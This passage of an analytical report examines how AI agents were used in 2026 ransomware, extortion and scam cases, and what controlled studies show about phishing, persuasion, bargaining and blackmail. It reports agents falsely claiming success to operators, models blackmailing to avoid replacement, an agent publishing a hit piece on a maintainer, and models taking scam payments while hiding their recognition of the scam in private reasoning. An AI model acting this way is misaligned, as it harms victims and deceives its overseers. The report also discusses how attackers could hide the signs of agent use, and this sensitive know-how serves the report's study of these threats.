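A third company, Gambit Security, gives a less favorable account of the agent. It found that most commands failed on the first attempt, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations*. Cursor, running a Claude model, then revised them. Some eventually worked, but for others the agent only reported to the attacker what it had tried. Sometimes the attacker set only a goal, such as finding out what a particular user was allowed to do, and sometimes the attacker named the tool or supplied a plan.

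People supervised this work, though how closely seems to have varied. CloudSEK presents Cursor mainly as a planning aid and places its use in the final weeks of a record that runs from April to July. Gambit dates the agent's work to between 8 April and 26 May. The difference is odd because, according to Markovic, the two companies apparently studied the same directory. Gambit may have counted the commands that the agent ran and CloudSEK the long planning conversations.

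Agents can also mislead the people who supervise them. Sophos' *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection* describes an attacker with links to ransomware who had several agents build hacking tools and test them against security products. After some revision, the agents reported almost universal success, but the test records didn't necessarily support that, and Sophos couldn't explain the discrepancy. An organiser who can't trust an agent's reports has to check its work, which reduces the labour saved.

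Reports on Aur0ra give several different numbers of victims, mostly because the numbers cover different things. For example, Meduza's *Reuters* (2026) relays a Reuters story that hackers used Cursor to break into seven companies, while CloudSEK counts more than twenty victims.

| Number | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| More than 20 | Organisations in nine countries that one affiliate compromised, April to July | CloudSEK |
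| 17 | Those where the affiliate got a working session or control of a large part of the network | CloudSEK |
| 10 | Victims against which attackers used the agent, 8 April to 26 May | Infosecurity Magazine, citing Gambit |
| 8 | A separate set of targets, which Gambit links to Aur0ra with medium confidence | Infosecurity Magazine, citing Gambit |
| 7 | Companies that hackers broke into using Cursor | Meduza, citing Reuters and Gambit |
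| 4 | The affiliate's victims that Aur0ra later named on its leak site | CloudSEK |
| 3 | Victims named on the leak site after agents had gained control in their networks | Markovic, citing Sophos |

The numbers overlap, so adding them would count some organisations twice. The seven may be those of the ten where the agent had some success. Ten is the most useful figure for estimating the agent's share of the work, and it is at most about half of the affiliate's victims.

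Only about one in five of those victims had been listed on the leak site. Some of the others may have paid quietly, and the affiliate may never have threatened the rest. The listings that did appear came between two weeks and a couple of months after the break-in. Cursor could speed up only the first part of that period.

Affiliates of two other ransomware groups divided the work in a similar way. A person wrote a prompt for each victim and reviewed every step, while commercial models carried out the intrusion. SOCRadar's *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware* (2026) calls this arrangement "AI-executed, human-approved". The operation also came to light because the affiliates had left servers exposed. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) reports that they targeted an estimated 62 organisations.

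One server held 8,257 messages from 133 sessions, or about 62 per session. Not every message would have needed a decision, but anyone who reviewed every step must have spent a lot of time reading. These affiliates evidently thought the review was worth the time, perhaps because they feared a mistake like JadePuffer's or a clumsy command that would alert the victim.

### 3AM and the signs of an agent

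In the third case, an affiliate of the 3AM ransomware group broke into a network of schools in Britain in September 2026 and moved from one school's systems into others. Baciu, who analyzed the attack for Bitdefender, called it a hybrid, carried out partly by a person and partly by an AI agent. Nobody found the attacker's files, so Baciu had to work out which commands came from the person and which from the agent using only the commands that arrived on the schools' machines.

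The timing of the attacker's commands suggests that a model wrote them. On 13 September the attacker ran a command that failed and repeated it unchanged 41 seconds later. The attacker tried a version with one small change 49 seconds after that, then a complete rewrite using a different tool after another 47 seconds. A person would normally need much longer to rewrite a command than to change one word of it, while a model takes roughly the same time for both.

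Nine retries each came between 40 and 101 seconds after the previous attempt, however much had changed between attempts. Starting a new task took minutes. Before the sequence on 13 September, simpler commands had arrived two to sixteen minutes apart, about as long as someone might take to read the output and decide what to do. Baciu interprets this timing to mean that a person chose the tasks and a model handled the retries.

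The commands also looked machine-written. The attacker kept numbered revisions of the same script and labelled its output. One command for the schools' backup software contradicted the manufacturer's documentation, a typical mistake for a model that writes commands without checking the documentation.

Such signs are fairly good evidence that a model wrote the commands, but much weaker evidence that it ran them. Baciu acknowledges that a person could have been copying error messages into a chatbot and pasting the answers back, as workers in scam compounds do with victims' messages. Forty seconds is enough time for that. JadePuffer's agent made a more complicated repair in 31 seconds and sent other commands within 11 or 12 seconds of the previous one, which leaves very little time for copying and pasting. The 3AM affiliate may therefore have used an agent, which would make the work supervised,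 or worked quickly with an ordinary chatbot, which would make it assisted.

Nine retries are also a small sample, and attackers could easily hide such evidence. An agent can wait a few random minutes between commands, and a program can strip comments from code before the code runs. Criminals who read these reports have a reason to do both if they want investigators to look for a person.

Investigators who have both the operators' instructions and the commands that reached the victims could use the Aur0ra records to test how often timing and style alone would have led to the right label. Until someone does, a label such as "hybrid" is an informed judgement with an unknown error rate.

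### How many ransomware attacks involve AI

Individual cases can't show how common ransomware attacks using AI agents are. In October 2026, a CBS News headline linked AI to 84% of ransomware attacks, and below it a former White House cyber chief warned that autonomous attacks were already here. The headline doesn't identify who produced the figure or what counted as a link to AI. Without that information, the figure can't support the warning or any other claim about autonomy.

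The number of AI ransomware attacks depends on which of Baciu's categories are counted. In an "AI-generated" attack, a model writes the malicious software. In an "AI-assisted" attack, human engineers use AI to build their tools faster. In an "AI-operated" attack, AI runs the intrusion itself. A count of all three could plausibly be very high by late 2026, because so many programmers now use AI. A count of AI-operated attacks alone would probably be far lower, since Bitdefender had not investigated one before the 3AM case, even one partly run by humans.

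In the Aur0ra case, the number of AI-linked attacks also depends on what counts as a link. All of the affiliate's twenty-odd attacks qualify if any use of AI in the operation is enough, about ten if an agent must have worked on the victim's network, and none if an agent must have run the attack from start to finish.

A 2025 working paper from the MIT Sloan School of Management gave a similar figure to the one in the CBS News headline, and was withdrawn after criticism. The newer figure could still be right, but the withdrawal is a good reason to ask for its definition and list of cases before repeating it. Another 84% figure, from Bitdefender, is unrelated to AI. It is the share of serious attacks, in a 2025 analysis of about 700,000 security incidents, that used legitimate programs already on the victim's machines.

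*Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness* (Palmer, 2026) reports on a survey of organisations hit by ransomware. Victims know how much damage an attack did but can't compare it with the same attack carried out without AI, so the two-thirds figure is better read as a measure of what they believe.

### Did an agent negotiate?

There is no evidence in any of these cases that an agent negotiated a ransom. JadePuffer's agent left a note and an email address, but nobody has reported a conversation. The evidence from 3AM consists of commands inside the schools' network, which don't show who would have answered an email about payment.

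Aur0ra is the most informative case because CloudSEK used a key hidden in the group's ransomware to read a finished negotiation between the affiliate and one victim. The affiliate opened with a demand and set a deadline, after which Aur0ra would publish the data. The two sides settled, and once the victim had committed to paying, the affiliate added a line discouraging further contact. Other Aur0ra negotiations reportedly go much the same way.

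CloudSEK attributes the affiliate's side of the negotiations to a person and doesn't mention any use of AI in it. The company had the affiliate's conversations with Cursor, so it would probably have noticed any help from that tool, though the affiliate could have used another chatbot to polish the messages. A routine this predictable looks easy to automate. Perhaps the affiliate saw no need, because a handful of negotiations take little time compared with twenty break-ins, and each could be worth a lot of money.

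The wallet that the affiliate gave the victim held 7 bitcoins when CloudSEK checked it, and the company thinks they came from several victims. With the tracing firm TRM Labs, CloudSEK identified two confirmed payments to Aur0ra and two more that probably came from other victims. The operation therefore does get paid, and agents did part of the work in some of its attacks, but it is unclear whether the agent worked on the victims who paid.

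Ransomware groups normally take a fixed share of each ransom, but the four payments were split 35/65, 21/79, 46/54 and 40/60. CloudSEK's contacts said that Aur0ra and its affiliates agree on the split separately for each victim. If an agent negotiated with victims, the criminals would still have to negotiate the split among themselves.

Attackers have automated the sorting of stolen data more than negotiation. The INC and Gentlemen affiliates used AI to track their victims, stolen passwords and the progress of each attack. They prioritised files from finance, personnel, legal and executive departments, which are most likely to show what a victim can afford and what it would not want published. This evidence comes from the affiliates' own servers, so it is more reliable than any public statements they might have made.

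Criminals' public statements about AI are hard to assess because gangs that want affiliates have an incentive to sound advanced. In the first half of 2026, criminals advertised more AI capability than buyers could get. ZeroFox saw a surge in criminal chatbots on forums and Telegram during that period, but hadn't yet seen anyone selling a ready-made toolkit for attacks by AI agents.

The headline of TechRadar's *'We are too busy currently'* describes hackers who launch so many attacks with AI that they have no time to collect the ransoms. Their claim may be an excuse or a boast. If it is true, they have automated their break-ins but not the negotiation and collection that follow, since an agent that could do both would have cleared the backlog.

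Agents have automated the most work in payment card theft, which involves no negotiation. *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* (Sela, 2026) describes a campaign that Gambit reconstructed from the operator's server. Between 10 and 15 September 2026, agents running almost unattended began 105 attacks on online retailers and other companies, and got into at least 27. The campaign cost about $25 per target and took at least 600,000 payment card records from two companies.

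A card thief can sell stolen records without speaking to the company that lost them. In some of these break-ins, the agent carelessly deleted the company's data while cleaning up after itself, which did the thief no harm. An extorter whose agent did the same would have lost its leverage over the company, as JadePuffer did.

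## Tests of target research, negotiation and blackmail

Records from real campaigns contain little evidence about whether an AI agent can research a particular person, and no clear example of an agent bargaining with a victim. Researchers have tested these abilities in controlled conditions, usually one at a time and with a harmless task in place of the crime.

### Researching a target

A threat is more frightening if the sender clearly knows who the recipient is. Spear phishing, which means sending a deceptive message tailored to one person, takes the same kind of research into the target. It is also easier to test ethically than extortion, because a participant only has to click a harmless link.

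*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that researched people and wrote emails to them without human help. OpenAI's GPT-4o searched the web for each person and compiled a profile, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the message. The researchers recruited 101 people, mainly around universities, who expected to receive targeted marketing emails. They randomly divided the participants into four groups of about 25 and counted how many clicked the link.

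Of the people sent an ordinary spam email, 12% clicked. The rate was 54% for an email written by human experts, 54% for the automated emails, and 56% for AI emails that a person could improve. The AI emails clearly did better than ordinary spam. It is less certain that they matched the experts' email, because the groups were so small that the true difference could have been more than 20 percentage points in either direction.

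The experts also had an easier job than the AI. They wrote one email offering a place on a research project and sent it to everyone in their group, while the AI tailored each email to the recipient's projects, interests and colleagues. The recipients had a lot in common, and tailoring brought no visible improvement over one good email. It should matter more when no single story would suit all the targets, as with the people in a stolen customer database.

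The tool found accurate and useful information about 88% of participants and produced an inaccurate profile for 4%. Participants had already told the researchers their affiliation and field, which made it easier to find the right person. An extorter with stolen records would often know as much. An inaccurate profile probably weakens a threat more than it weakens a phishing email, because a threat that names the wrong employer is hard to believe. But a 4% error rate would matter little to an extorter who writes to thousands of people.

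Other groups may be much harder to fool. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) cites a later study in which phishing emails from six models deceived 11% of older volunteers. The rate seems to depend heavily on who receives the email and what the sender knows about them, so neither 54% nor 11% predicts how well a real campaign would do.

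*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) tested emails that a model had written using people's public social media posts. Participants rated how suspicious emails seemed, without knowing that the study was about AI. Those shown real spear-phishing emails from the archive of the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, rated them 1.61 points more suspicious than harmless emails, while those shown the AI's emails rated them 0.36 points less suspicious than harmless ones. The comparison probably overstates the AI's advantage, because emails usually reach such an archive after someone has noticed something wrong with them. Even so, people who find phishing emails less suspicious than harmless ones can't protect themselves by looking out for suspicious messages.

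Agents can also work out who is behind an anonymous account. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) tested this on profiles whose owners were known. A model first removed links, usernames and anything else that identified the owner directly, but left in details such as institutions, interests and the names of people the owner knew. Agents with web search then tried to identify the owner. The paper concludes that agents can do the whole task by themselves.

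This ability could be more useful to an extorter than good phishing. When someone writes anonymously about an illness, an affair or their employer, their identity is the secret, so an agent that discovers it gains leverage without breaking into anything. However, the people in this test had never tried to hide, and people who want to stay anonymous are less likely to mention their workplace or their friends' names.

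### Persuading people

An extorter also has to make the target believe things, some of which may be false. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared how well Claude 3.5 Sonnet and people paid for success could persuade others. Of 1,242 people recruited online, 888 took a quiz of ten two-choice questions, earning money for correct answers. Some took it alone, and the rest chatted with a persuader, either Claude or one of the other 354 participants. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer.

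Quiz takers chose the wrong answer 46% of the time when Claude argued for it and 35% of the time when a person did. Many would have got those questions wrong anyway. Compared with people who took the quiz alone, Claude reduced accuracy by 15 percentage points and the human persuaders reduced it by 8. The human persuaders had more reason to try hard than the university staff in the seven-day trust experiment, but they were still amateurs.

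Claude's advantage shrank as the quiz went on. Claude began about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders and lost about a point with each question, while the humans' success stayed level. Quiz takers seem to have learned that Claude was unreliable. After Claude argued for a wrong answer and they stayed confident of the right one, their rate of agreement with it fell from 73% to 61%. The same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference.

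If the same thing happens under threat, a victim who catches an agent in one lie, perhaps about how many files it has, will be less likely to believe the next. Claude's style may make this worse, because an obvious error does more damage to the credibility of someone who sounds certain about everything. Its chats averaged 70 words per question, against 14 for people, and it used more words like "completely" and "totally", which the researchers think may explain part of its success.

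A follow-up with DeepSeek v3 found no significant overall advantage over people, although the model was better at arguing for wrong answers (35% against 28%). The follow-up reused the human persuaders from the first experiment, which weakens the comparison. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that some studies find models at least as persuasive as people while others find them worse, and that the context of each study explains much of the disagreement. Quiz results therefore can't be applied to threats with much confidence. The quiz tested persuasion about factual claims, which are similar to "I have your files", but it did not test threats of future action such as "I will publish them on Friday".

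### Bargaining over a price

Most tests of negotiation involve ordinary deals. The largest test, reported in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), was a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Each agent negotiated with every other over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease and a job offer, and could leave without a deal. This produced about 120,000 negotiations.

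Agents instructed to be warm reached more deals but got less from each. Dominant agents, which pressed their own interests harder, got more from the deals they reached. An extorter probably faces a similar choice, since an aggressive negotiator may get more from the victims who pay but drive others to refuse.

However, the agents were bargaining with other agents, and some entrants did well with tricks that work only on an AI. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) similarly warns that small models such as GPT-4o-mini sometimes get low prices through unusual moves that would probably stall with a human. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people's and agents' ratings of the experience of negotiating with an agent were moderately correlated (0.54). This supports the idea that warmth works on people too, but the ratings don't measure how much money people would give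 up.

Newer models are probably better negotiators. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) tested agents negotiating simulated supply contracts, where each side had information the other lacked. More capable models realised more of the possible gains from trade and were better at avoiding contracts that left them worse off than no deal.

Capable agents don't necessarily negotiate shrewdly, though. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, told agents what the other side cared about. The agents understood this early and accurately, but it didn't reliably get them better terms. They made concessions the other side would value without asking for enough in return, and the final agreement depended heavily on the opening offers.

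This matters for extortion because an agent can use stolen financial records to work out what a victim can afford, as one did for GTG-2002, the criminal who ran the 2025 campaign with Claude Code. An agent could read those records perfectly, set a sensible opening demand, and then concede most of it. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) summarises another study that points in the same direction, in which groups of people and groups of models did about equally well overall in bargaining games. The models made cautious proposals that the other players usually accepted, while people asked for more and were refused more often. An organiser could try to correct this by setting a minimum price.

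### Bargaining under threat

If a buyer walks away from negotiations over a chair, they keep their money and the seller keeps the chair, but an extortion victim who refuses to pay may suffer the threatened harm. Paying makes sense only if it seems likely to prevent that harm.

Suppose that publication would cost the victim an amount *L*. The victim thinks the extorter will publish with probability *p* if they refuse and *q* if they pay. Refusing then has an expected cost of *pL*, and paying a ransom *R* has an expected cost of *R* + *qL*, so a victim who cares only about money should pay no more than:

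*R* = (*p* − *q*) × *L*

One of the invented dental clinics from earlier would lose $200,000 if its patient files became public. If the owner thinks publication is 90% likely without payment and 40% likely with it, the most she should pay is $100,000. If she suspects a bluff and lowers the 90% to 60%, the most she should pay falls to $40,000, even though the files and the possible damage are the same.

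A negotiator under these conditions has to seem both ruthless and trustworthy, to keep *p* high and *q* low. None of the sales tests measures this. The seller of the chair, for example, doesn't have to prove that the chair exists or promise not to sell it again.

In most of the bargaining tests, delay wastes time for both sides, but an extortion victim can use the time to restore backups, warn customers or find out whether the extorter really has the files. Any of these may lower *p* or *L*. Victims can also call the police, which has no equivalent in an ordinary purchase. Extorters set short deadlines partly to prevent these responses.

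Carrying out a threat usually earns the extorter nothing from that victim, so the victim has some reason to doubt it, and should doubt it more if carrying it out is expensive. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) includes written threats in its test material, with a stated cost to the person making them. In one, a man hints to a mayor that he could hire an investigator to look for damaging information. The paper aims to make AI agents safer when others threaten them, so its tests are little evidence of how skilled an agent is at threatening people.

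Automation could make some threats more believable. A person may relent or get nervous, but an unattended program set to publish the files at midnight will do so unless someone stops it, and pleading with it may be useless. A victim who believes this will put *p* close to 100%. The same victim may be less confident that the program will delete the files afterwards, particularly after reading about an agent that lost its own decryption key. A victim who recognises an AI could also try to talk the price down with the kinds of tricks that worked between agents in Vaccaro and colleagues' competition. Nobody seems to have tested the net effect on real people.

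### Blackmail without instructions

AI models have attempted blackmail in tests without being asked. Fortune (2025) reported on a test of Claude Opus 4 in which the model was going to be replaced and had information that an engineer was having an affair. In most runs, it threatened to expose the affair if the replacement went ahead.

A wider study that year, *Agentic Misalignment*, gave models from several developers a similar role, as agents with access to a fictional company's email. According to Fortune, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

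The 96% figure does not measure the chance that an agent in a real office will blackmail somebody, because the scenario was contrived. The researchers gave the model both a reason to resist and a secret to use, a combination that few real agents will come across. Anthropic itself used the words "extremely contrived" about a harsher experiment in the same research, in which a model could let an executive die by cancelling an emergency alert.

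It does much less to weaken what the test implies about ability. Without instructions, the models recognised an affair as leverage, connected it to a demand and wrote the threat. An organiser who has stolen a company's mail needs an agent to do those things, and can supply the motive. One of GTG-2002's "profit plans" was to extort individuals whose details appeared in the stolen data, and mid-2025 models could apparently do the thinking this requires, at least when the secret was easy to find. Such secrets are rarer in a real mailbox, which holds years of irrelevant messages. The test also did not show whether a real engineer would have given in.

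The 2025 rates come from older models and are a poor guide to current ones, which have had different training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) discusses the blackmail finding as one of several problems that surfaced in the Claude 4 family, the first model family whose alignment Anthropic assessed during training.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, describes four further failures in newer frontier models acting as agents: sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling, and coaching whistleblowers. Blackmail isn't among the four, but its absence is only weak evidence that 2026 models would never attempt it. For an organiser, assistance with fraud is the more useful failure, because the agent goes along with someone else's crime.

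### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026, an agent put pressure on a real person, Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Willison (2026) recounts that a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun, apparently an AI agent running on the open-source program OpenClaw, submitted a small performance improvement. Shambaugh closed the submission, and the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice.

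In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explains that matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new code, and that he had set this task aside for beginners to learn on. He regards the 1,100-word post as an attempt to shame him into accepting the change. It wasn't extortion in the strict sense, because the agent published the damaging material without first threatening to. The attempt also failed, and the maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to accept from anyone.

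Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked to its post rather than his. This is only his impression of comments about himself, but it suggests that the post was written well enough to persuade strangers.

It is harder to tell whether a person ordered the attack. Shambaugh collected the account's public activity and found that it had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and had published the post 8 hours into that period. No person works like that, so a program was almost certainly running the account. But an operator could have typed one instruction during those hours without changing the activity log much.

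The operator later came forward anonymously. They described the agent as a social experiment and said they had neither ordered the post nor read it beforehand. They usually gave the agent instructions of five to ten words, such as to respond to comments without asking the operator first. They also shared the file that defined the agent's personality, which the agent could edit. It contained instructions to have strong opinions and not to back down, but also not to be an asshole, and it did not mention attacking people.

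Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an AI. These estimates seem reasonable, though nobody can check the operator's story, and an operator who had ordered the attack would have good reason to tell the same one. The agent was autonomous in this episode if the operator's account is true, and supervised if the operator ordered the attack.

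The operator also switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. This would make the case hard to reconstruct from any one company's records.

Shambaugh argues that whether the operator ordered the post matters less than people think. If the operator did, anyone can now have an agent research and defame a stranger cheaply. He expects one person with a hundred agents to be able to harm thousands. The research and writing would cost very little, but his own case attracted attention largely because it was new, and few people would read the thousandth such post. A threat to publish one might still frighten somebody whose employer searches for their name.

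### Will models refuse to help?

Model refusals limit what an organiser can automate. Mai and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute tested 14 models on romance scams, the impersonation of chief executives and identity theft. Police and policy experts checked the scenarios. Each conversation contained 12 requests, ranging from planning to avoiding detection, and another model graded more than 20,000 responses for how usable they were.

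The models refused or gave only generic information in 88.5% of cases, and gave ready-to-use material or better in 5.6%. Two models altered to remove their safety training gave ready-to-use material or better in 22.5% of cases. Newer and larger models weren't clearly more helpful, so safety training seems to have mattered more than size.

The test measured only how much a model assists a person who asks for information. Developers have also run tests that are closer to an agent's work, and Squire describes two of them. In OpenAI's MakeMePay, one model plays a con artist and tries to get money from another model that has just received $100. Google DeepMind's Money Talks also involves a money giveaway. OpenAI has published MakeMePay results in its system cards, including the one for o1 in December 2024. Both tests measure persuasion, and neither includes a threat.

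Squire's own study measured willingness in ten more recent models. Each model took part in 120 conversations, playing a seller who collects a delivery fee in advance.

| Model | Refused, or warned the buyer | Agreed to payment on delivery | Buyer paid in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 | 88 | 25 |
| Muse Spark | 55 | 1 | 58 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 41 | 78 |
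| Qwen 3.8 | 0 | 12 | 89 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol Pro | 0 | 29 | 90 |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 0 | 1 | 92 |
| Kimi K3 | 13 | 4 | 99 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 10 | 102 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1 | 2 | 104 |

In the remaining conversations, the buyer walked away or the two sides reached no agreement. Opus refused or warned in only 7 conversations, but it took money in only 25 because it usually let the buyer pay on delivery. Its refusal rate alone would have made it look about as dangerous as Kimi. In 133 conversations, a model took the money even after recognising the scam, and in 130 of those it mentioned the scam only in its private reasoning. Some models, most often Opus, also suspected a test, so they might behave worse with a real buyer.

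The models refused far less often here than in Mai and colleagues' test. The wording of the requests is part of the reason, and the choice of models may be too. Many of Mai and colleagues' requests stated a criminal purpose, whereas Squire's instructions never mentioned a scam, and a delivery fee is a normal charge. An extorter can't hide the crime so easily, because the threat has to appear in the message. Models will therefore probably refuse to write threats more often than they refuse to run this scam. They don't always refuse, however, and in 2025 Claude wrote GTG-2002's ransom notes.

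No public test appears to cover a whole coercion campaign, from choosing a victim to collecting the money. The closest is a fraud test in *When AI Agents Collude Online* (2025), in which groups of agents on a simulated social network posted lures, built trust in private and asked for transfers. More capable models generally defrauded more of the simulated users. Fraudsters using DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in about 60% of conversations and reached 41% of the population, partly by promoting one another's posts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined to act more often than any other model, but still only 0.3% of the time.

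A similar simulation could give the targets a secret to protect and let them refuse, stall or report the threat to a simulated police force. It would show whether an agent can keep track of hundreds of victims, stick to its deadlines and avoid destroying its leverage. It would poorly predict how many real people would pay, because the simulated victims would be models, which have nothing to lose.

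## Which work still needs people, and what it costs

No public test covers a whole coercion campaign, so the best way to find out which work still needs people is to compare the real cases step by step. For the scam compounds, "leverage" in the table means the target's trust, and "negotiating" means the final stage, when a senior operator presses for money.

| Case | Choosing targets | Obtaining leverage | Contact and threat | Negotiating | Collecting payment | Laundering |
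|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scam compounds, 2024–25 | Human | Assisted | Assisted | Human | Human | Human |
| Sexual extortion | Unknown | Assisted | Assisted | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| GTG-2002, 2025 | Supervised | Supervised | Supervised | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| JadePuffer, June 2026 | Human | Autonomous | Autonomous | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Aur0ra affiliate, 2026 | Human | Supervised | Human | Human | Human | Unknown |
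| INC and Gentlemen affiliates, 2026 | Unknown | Supervised | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| 3AM affiliate, 2026 | Unknown | Assisted or supervised | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Agents have made the most progress in obtaining leverage. An agent breaking into a network gets quick, clear feedback, because a password either works or doesn't, and the agent can usually try again after a failure. Threats produce much poorer feedback, because a victim who doesn't reply may be terrified, indifferent or talking to the police. An extorter also can't retry a first threat on the same victim.

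In the last three columns, 16 of the 21 cells are unknown and the other five are human. The unknowns are partly because extorters usually negotiate in a private chat or mailbox, which investigators may not be able to see. For example, Claude wrote talking points for GTG-2002, but nobody outside the operation knows whether a negotiation followed.

People did the negotiating in both cases where outsiders could find out who did it. Chainalysis's *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026) mentions that researchers saw ransomware groups experimenting with AI-driven "negotiation interfaces" in mid-2025. Chainalysis, which sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, doesn't name the groups or say whether any victim paid. People probably still do most of the negotiating, but the evidence is too limited to rule out exceptions.

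### When contacting people pays

Cheap conversation matters most to an extorter who has to contact many people for each one who pays. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) explains that sending the first email costs a scammer almost nothing, but answering the replies takes a lot of work. A far-fetched story about Nigerian riches puts off nearly everyone who would have backed out later, so the scammer spends time only on the most promising people.

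The same reasoning gives a simple break-even rule for extortion. Let *c* be the cost of each contact, *G* the sum that a paying victim yields, and *h* the human cost of closing and laundering each payment. If an organiser contacts *N* people and a share *s* of them pay, the profit is:

*N* × [*s*(*G* − *h*) − *c*]

Contact is therefore profitable when *s* is greater than *c*/(*G* − *h*). This is equivalent to Herley's condition, *d* > *C*/(*G* + *C*), in which *G* is the net gain after all costs. Replacing his *G* with *G* − *h* − *c* gives the rule above.

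Suppose *G* is $2,000 and *h* is $500. If each contact costs $2, the organiser breaks even when 0.13% of people pay, or one in 750. If an agent cuts the cost to $0.05, the break-even share falls to 0.003%, or one in 30,000, so far more campaigns would be worth trying.

Cheap contact is worth much less when *h* is close to *G*. The next table, again with invented figures, shows the profit from contacting 100,000 people if 0.2% of them pay $2,000 each.

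| Human cost per payment (*h*) | Profit at $2 per contact | Profit at $0.05 per contact |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | $100,000 | $295,000 |
| $1,900 | −$180,000 | $15,000 |
| $2,000 | −$200,000 | −$5,000 |

Cheaper contact saves $195,000 in every row, but when *h* is $1,900 that saving turns a large loss into only a small profit. Making contact free would add just $5,000 to the profit, while cutting *h* to $500 would add $280,000. When *h* equals *G*, no response rate is high enough to make a profit.

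Automating the early stages can also create more work at the end. In the 300-person division that Gressel and colleagues studied, replacing all 260 chatters with agents would leave about 40 people. But if the agents found ten times as many willing victims, the organiser would need ten times as many senior operators to take their money, unless agents did that too.

The same problem could arise in attacks on companies. In *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds*, Hinton (2026) describes an attacker who used hundreds of AI agents against print-management servers at 395 organisations in 48 countries. The agents compromised at least 11 within 26 seconds. Hinton mentions no ransom demands. If the attacker had demanded a ransom from every organisation, and each negotiation had taken ten hours, one person would have needed about two years of full-time work to complete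 them all.

### Who gets contacted

Lower contact costs also change who receives threats. Herley assumes that a scammer scores each person by how likely they are to pay, then pursues everyone above a cut-off. In one of his examples, 1% of people would pay, and a payment is worth nine times the cost of a failed attempt. The score ranks a random payer above a random non-payer 90% of the time. At the most profitable cut-off, the scammer pursues 34% of the people who would pay and 1.3% of those who wouldn't.

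If the cost of an attempt fell to an eleventh of that, the best cut-off on the same curve would select 82% of the people who would pay and 18% of those who wouldn't. The number of victims who pay would rise about 2.4 times, while the number of people targeted who don't pay would rise fourteen times. Most of the extra threats would therefore go to people who never pay, and the organiser would have no reason to care how much fear those threats cause.

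Low costs also make it easier to get started. Herley considers an attacker who needs about 1,000 attempts for each success, on average. The first 1,000 attempts have a 37% chance of bringing in nothing, which would leave the attacker $20,000 in debt at $20 per attempt, but only $50 in debt at five cents. At the lower cost, an amateur could afford to keep trying and learn from the results which people are likely to pay.

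### Is trafficked labour still cheaper than AI?

Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked workers cost less than AI models. Compounds don't publish accounts, so there is no reliable figure for what a worker cost them in 2026, but the cost of AI models can be estimated.

In Squire's study, AI sellers who collected a delivery fee cost about 2.5 cents per payment, which works out to about 1.5 cents per conversation. Romance-baiting takes much more text. Gressel and colleagues' agent reread the last 20 messages and a summary of earlier days before each reply, and model providers normally charge for the text a model reads as well as the text it writes. If a day's chat with one target costs ten times as much as one of Squire's conversations, replacing a worker who handles 50 targets would cost about $7.50 a day.

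At that price, an agent could well be cheaper than a person whom the organiser must feed, house and guard, and may have bought from a recruiter. Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, the trafficked worker who posed as Ella, paid about $5,300 for his release, enough to run the agent for nearly two years. His captors presumably valued the money more than his future work, or knew they could easily replace him.

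But the estimate depends heavily on how much text a romance scam takes. If a day's chat costs a hundred times as much as one of Squire's conversations, the bill rises to $75 a day and the insiders are probably still right. Trafficked workers can also bring in money outside the scams, because bosses charge them inflated prices and make them pay for their release. An organiser who replaced them with software would lose that income.

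The insiders' claim was plausible when they made it in 2024 and 2025. By late 2026, the price of AI models alone probably doesn't explain why compounds still recruit people. The cheapest models may also be good enough. In Squire's tests, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small, fast model judging by its name, took the buyer's money more often than any other model.

### How many companies pay

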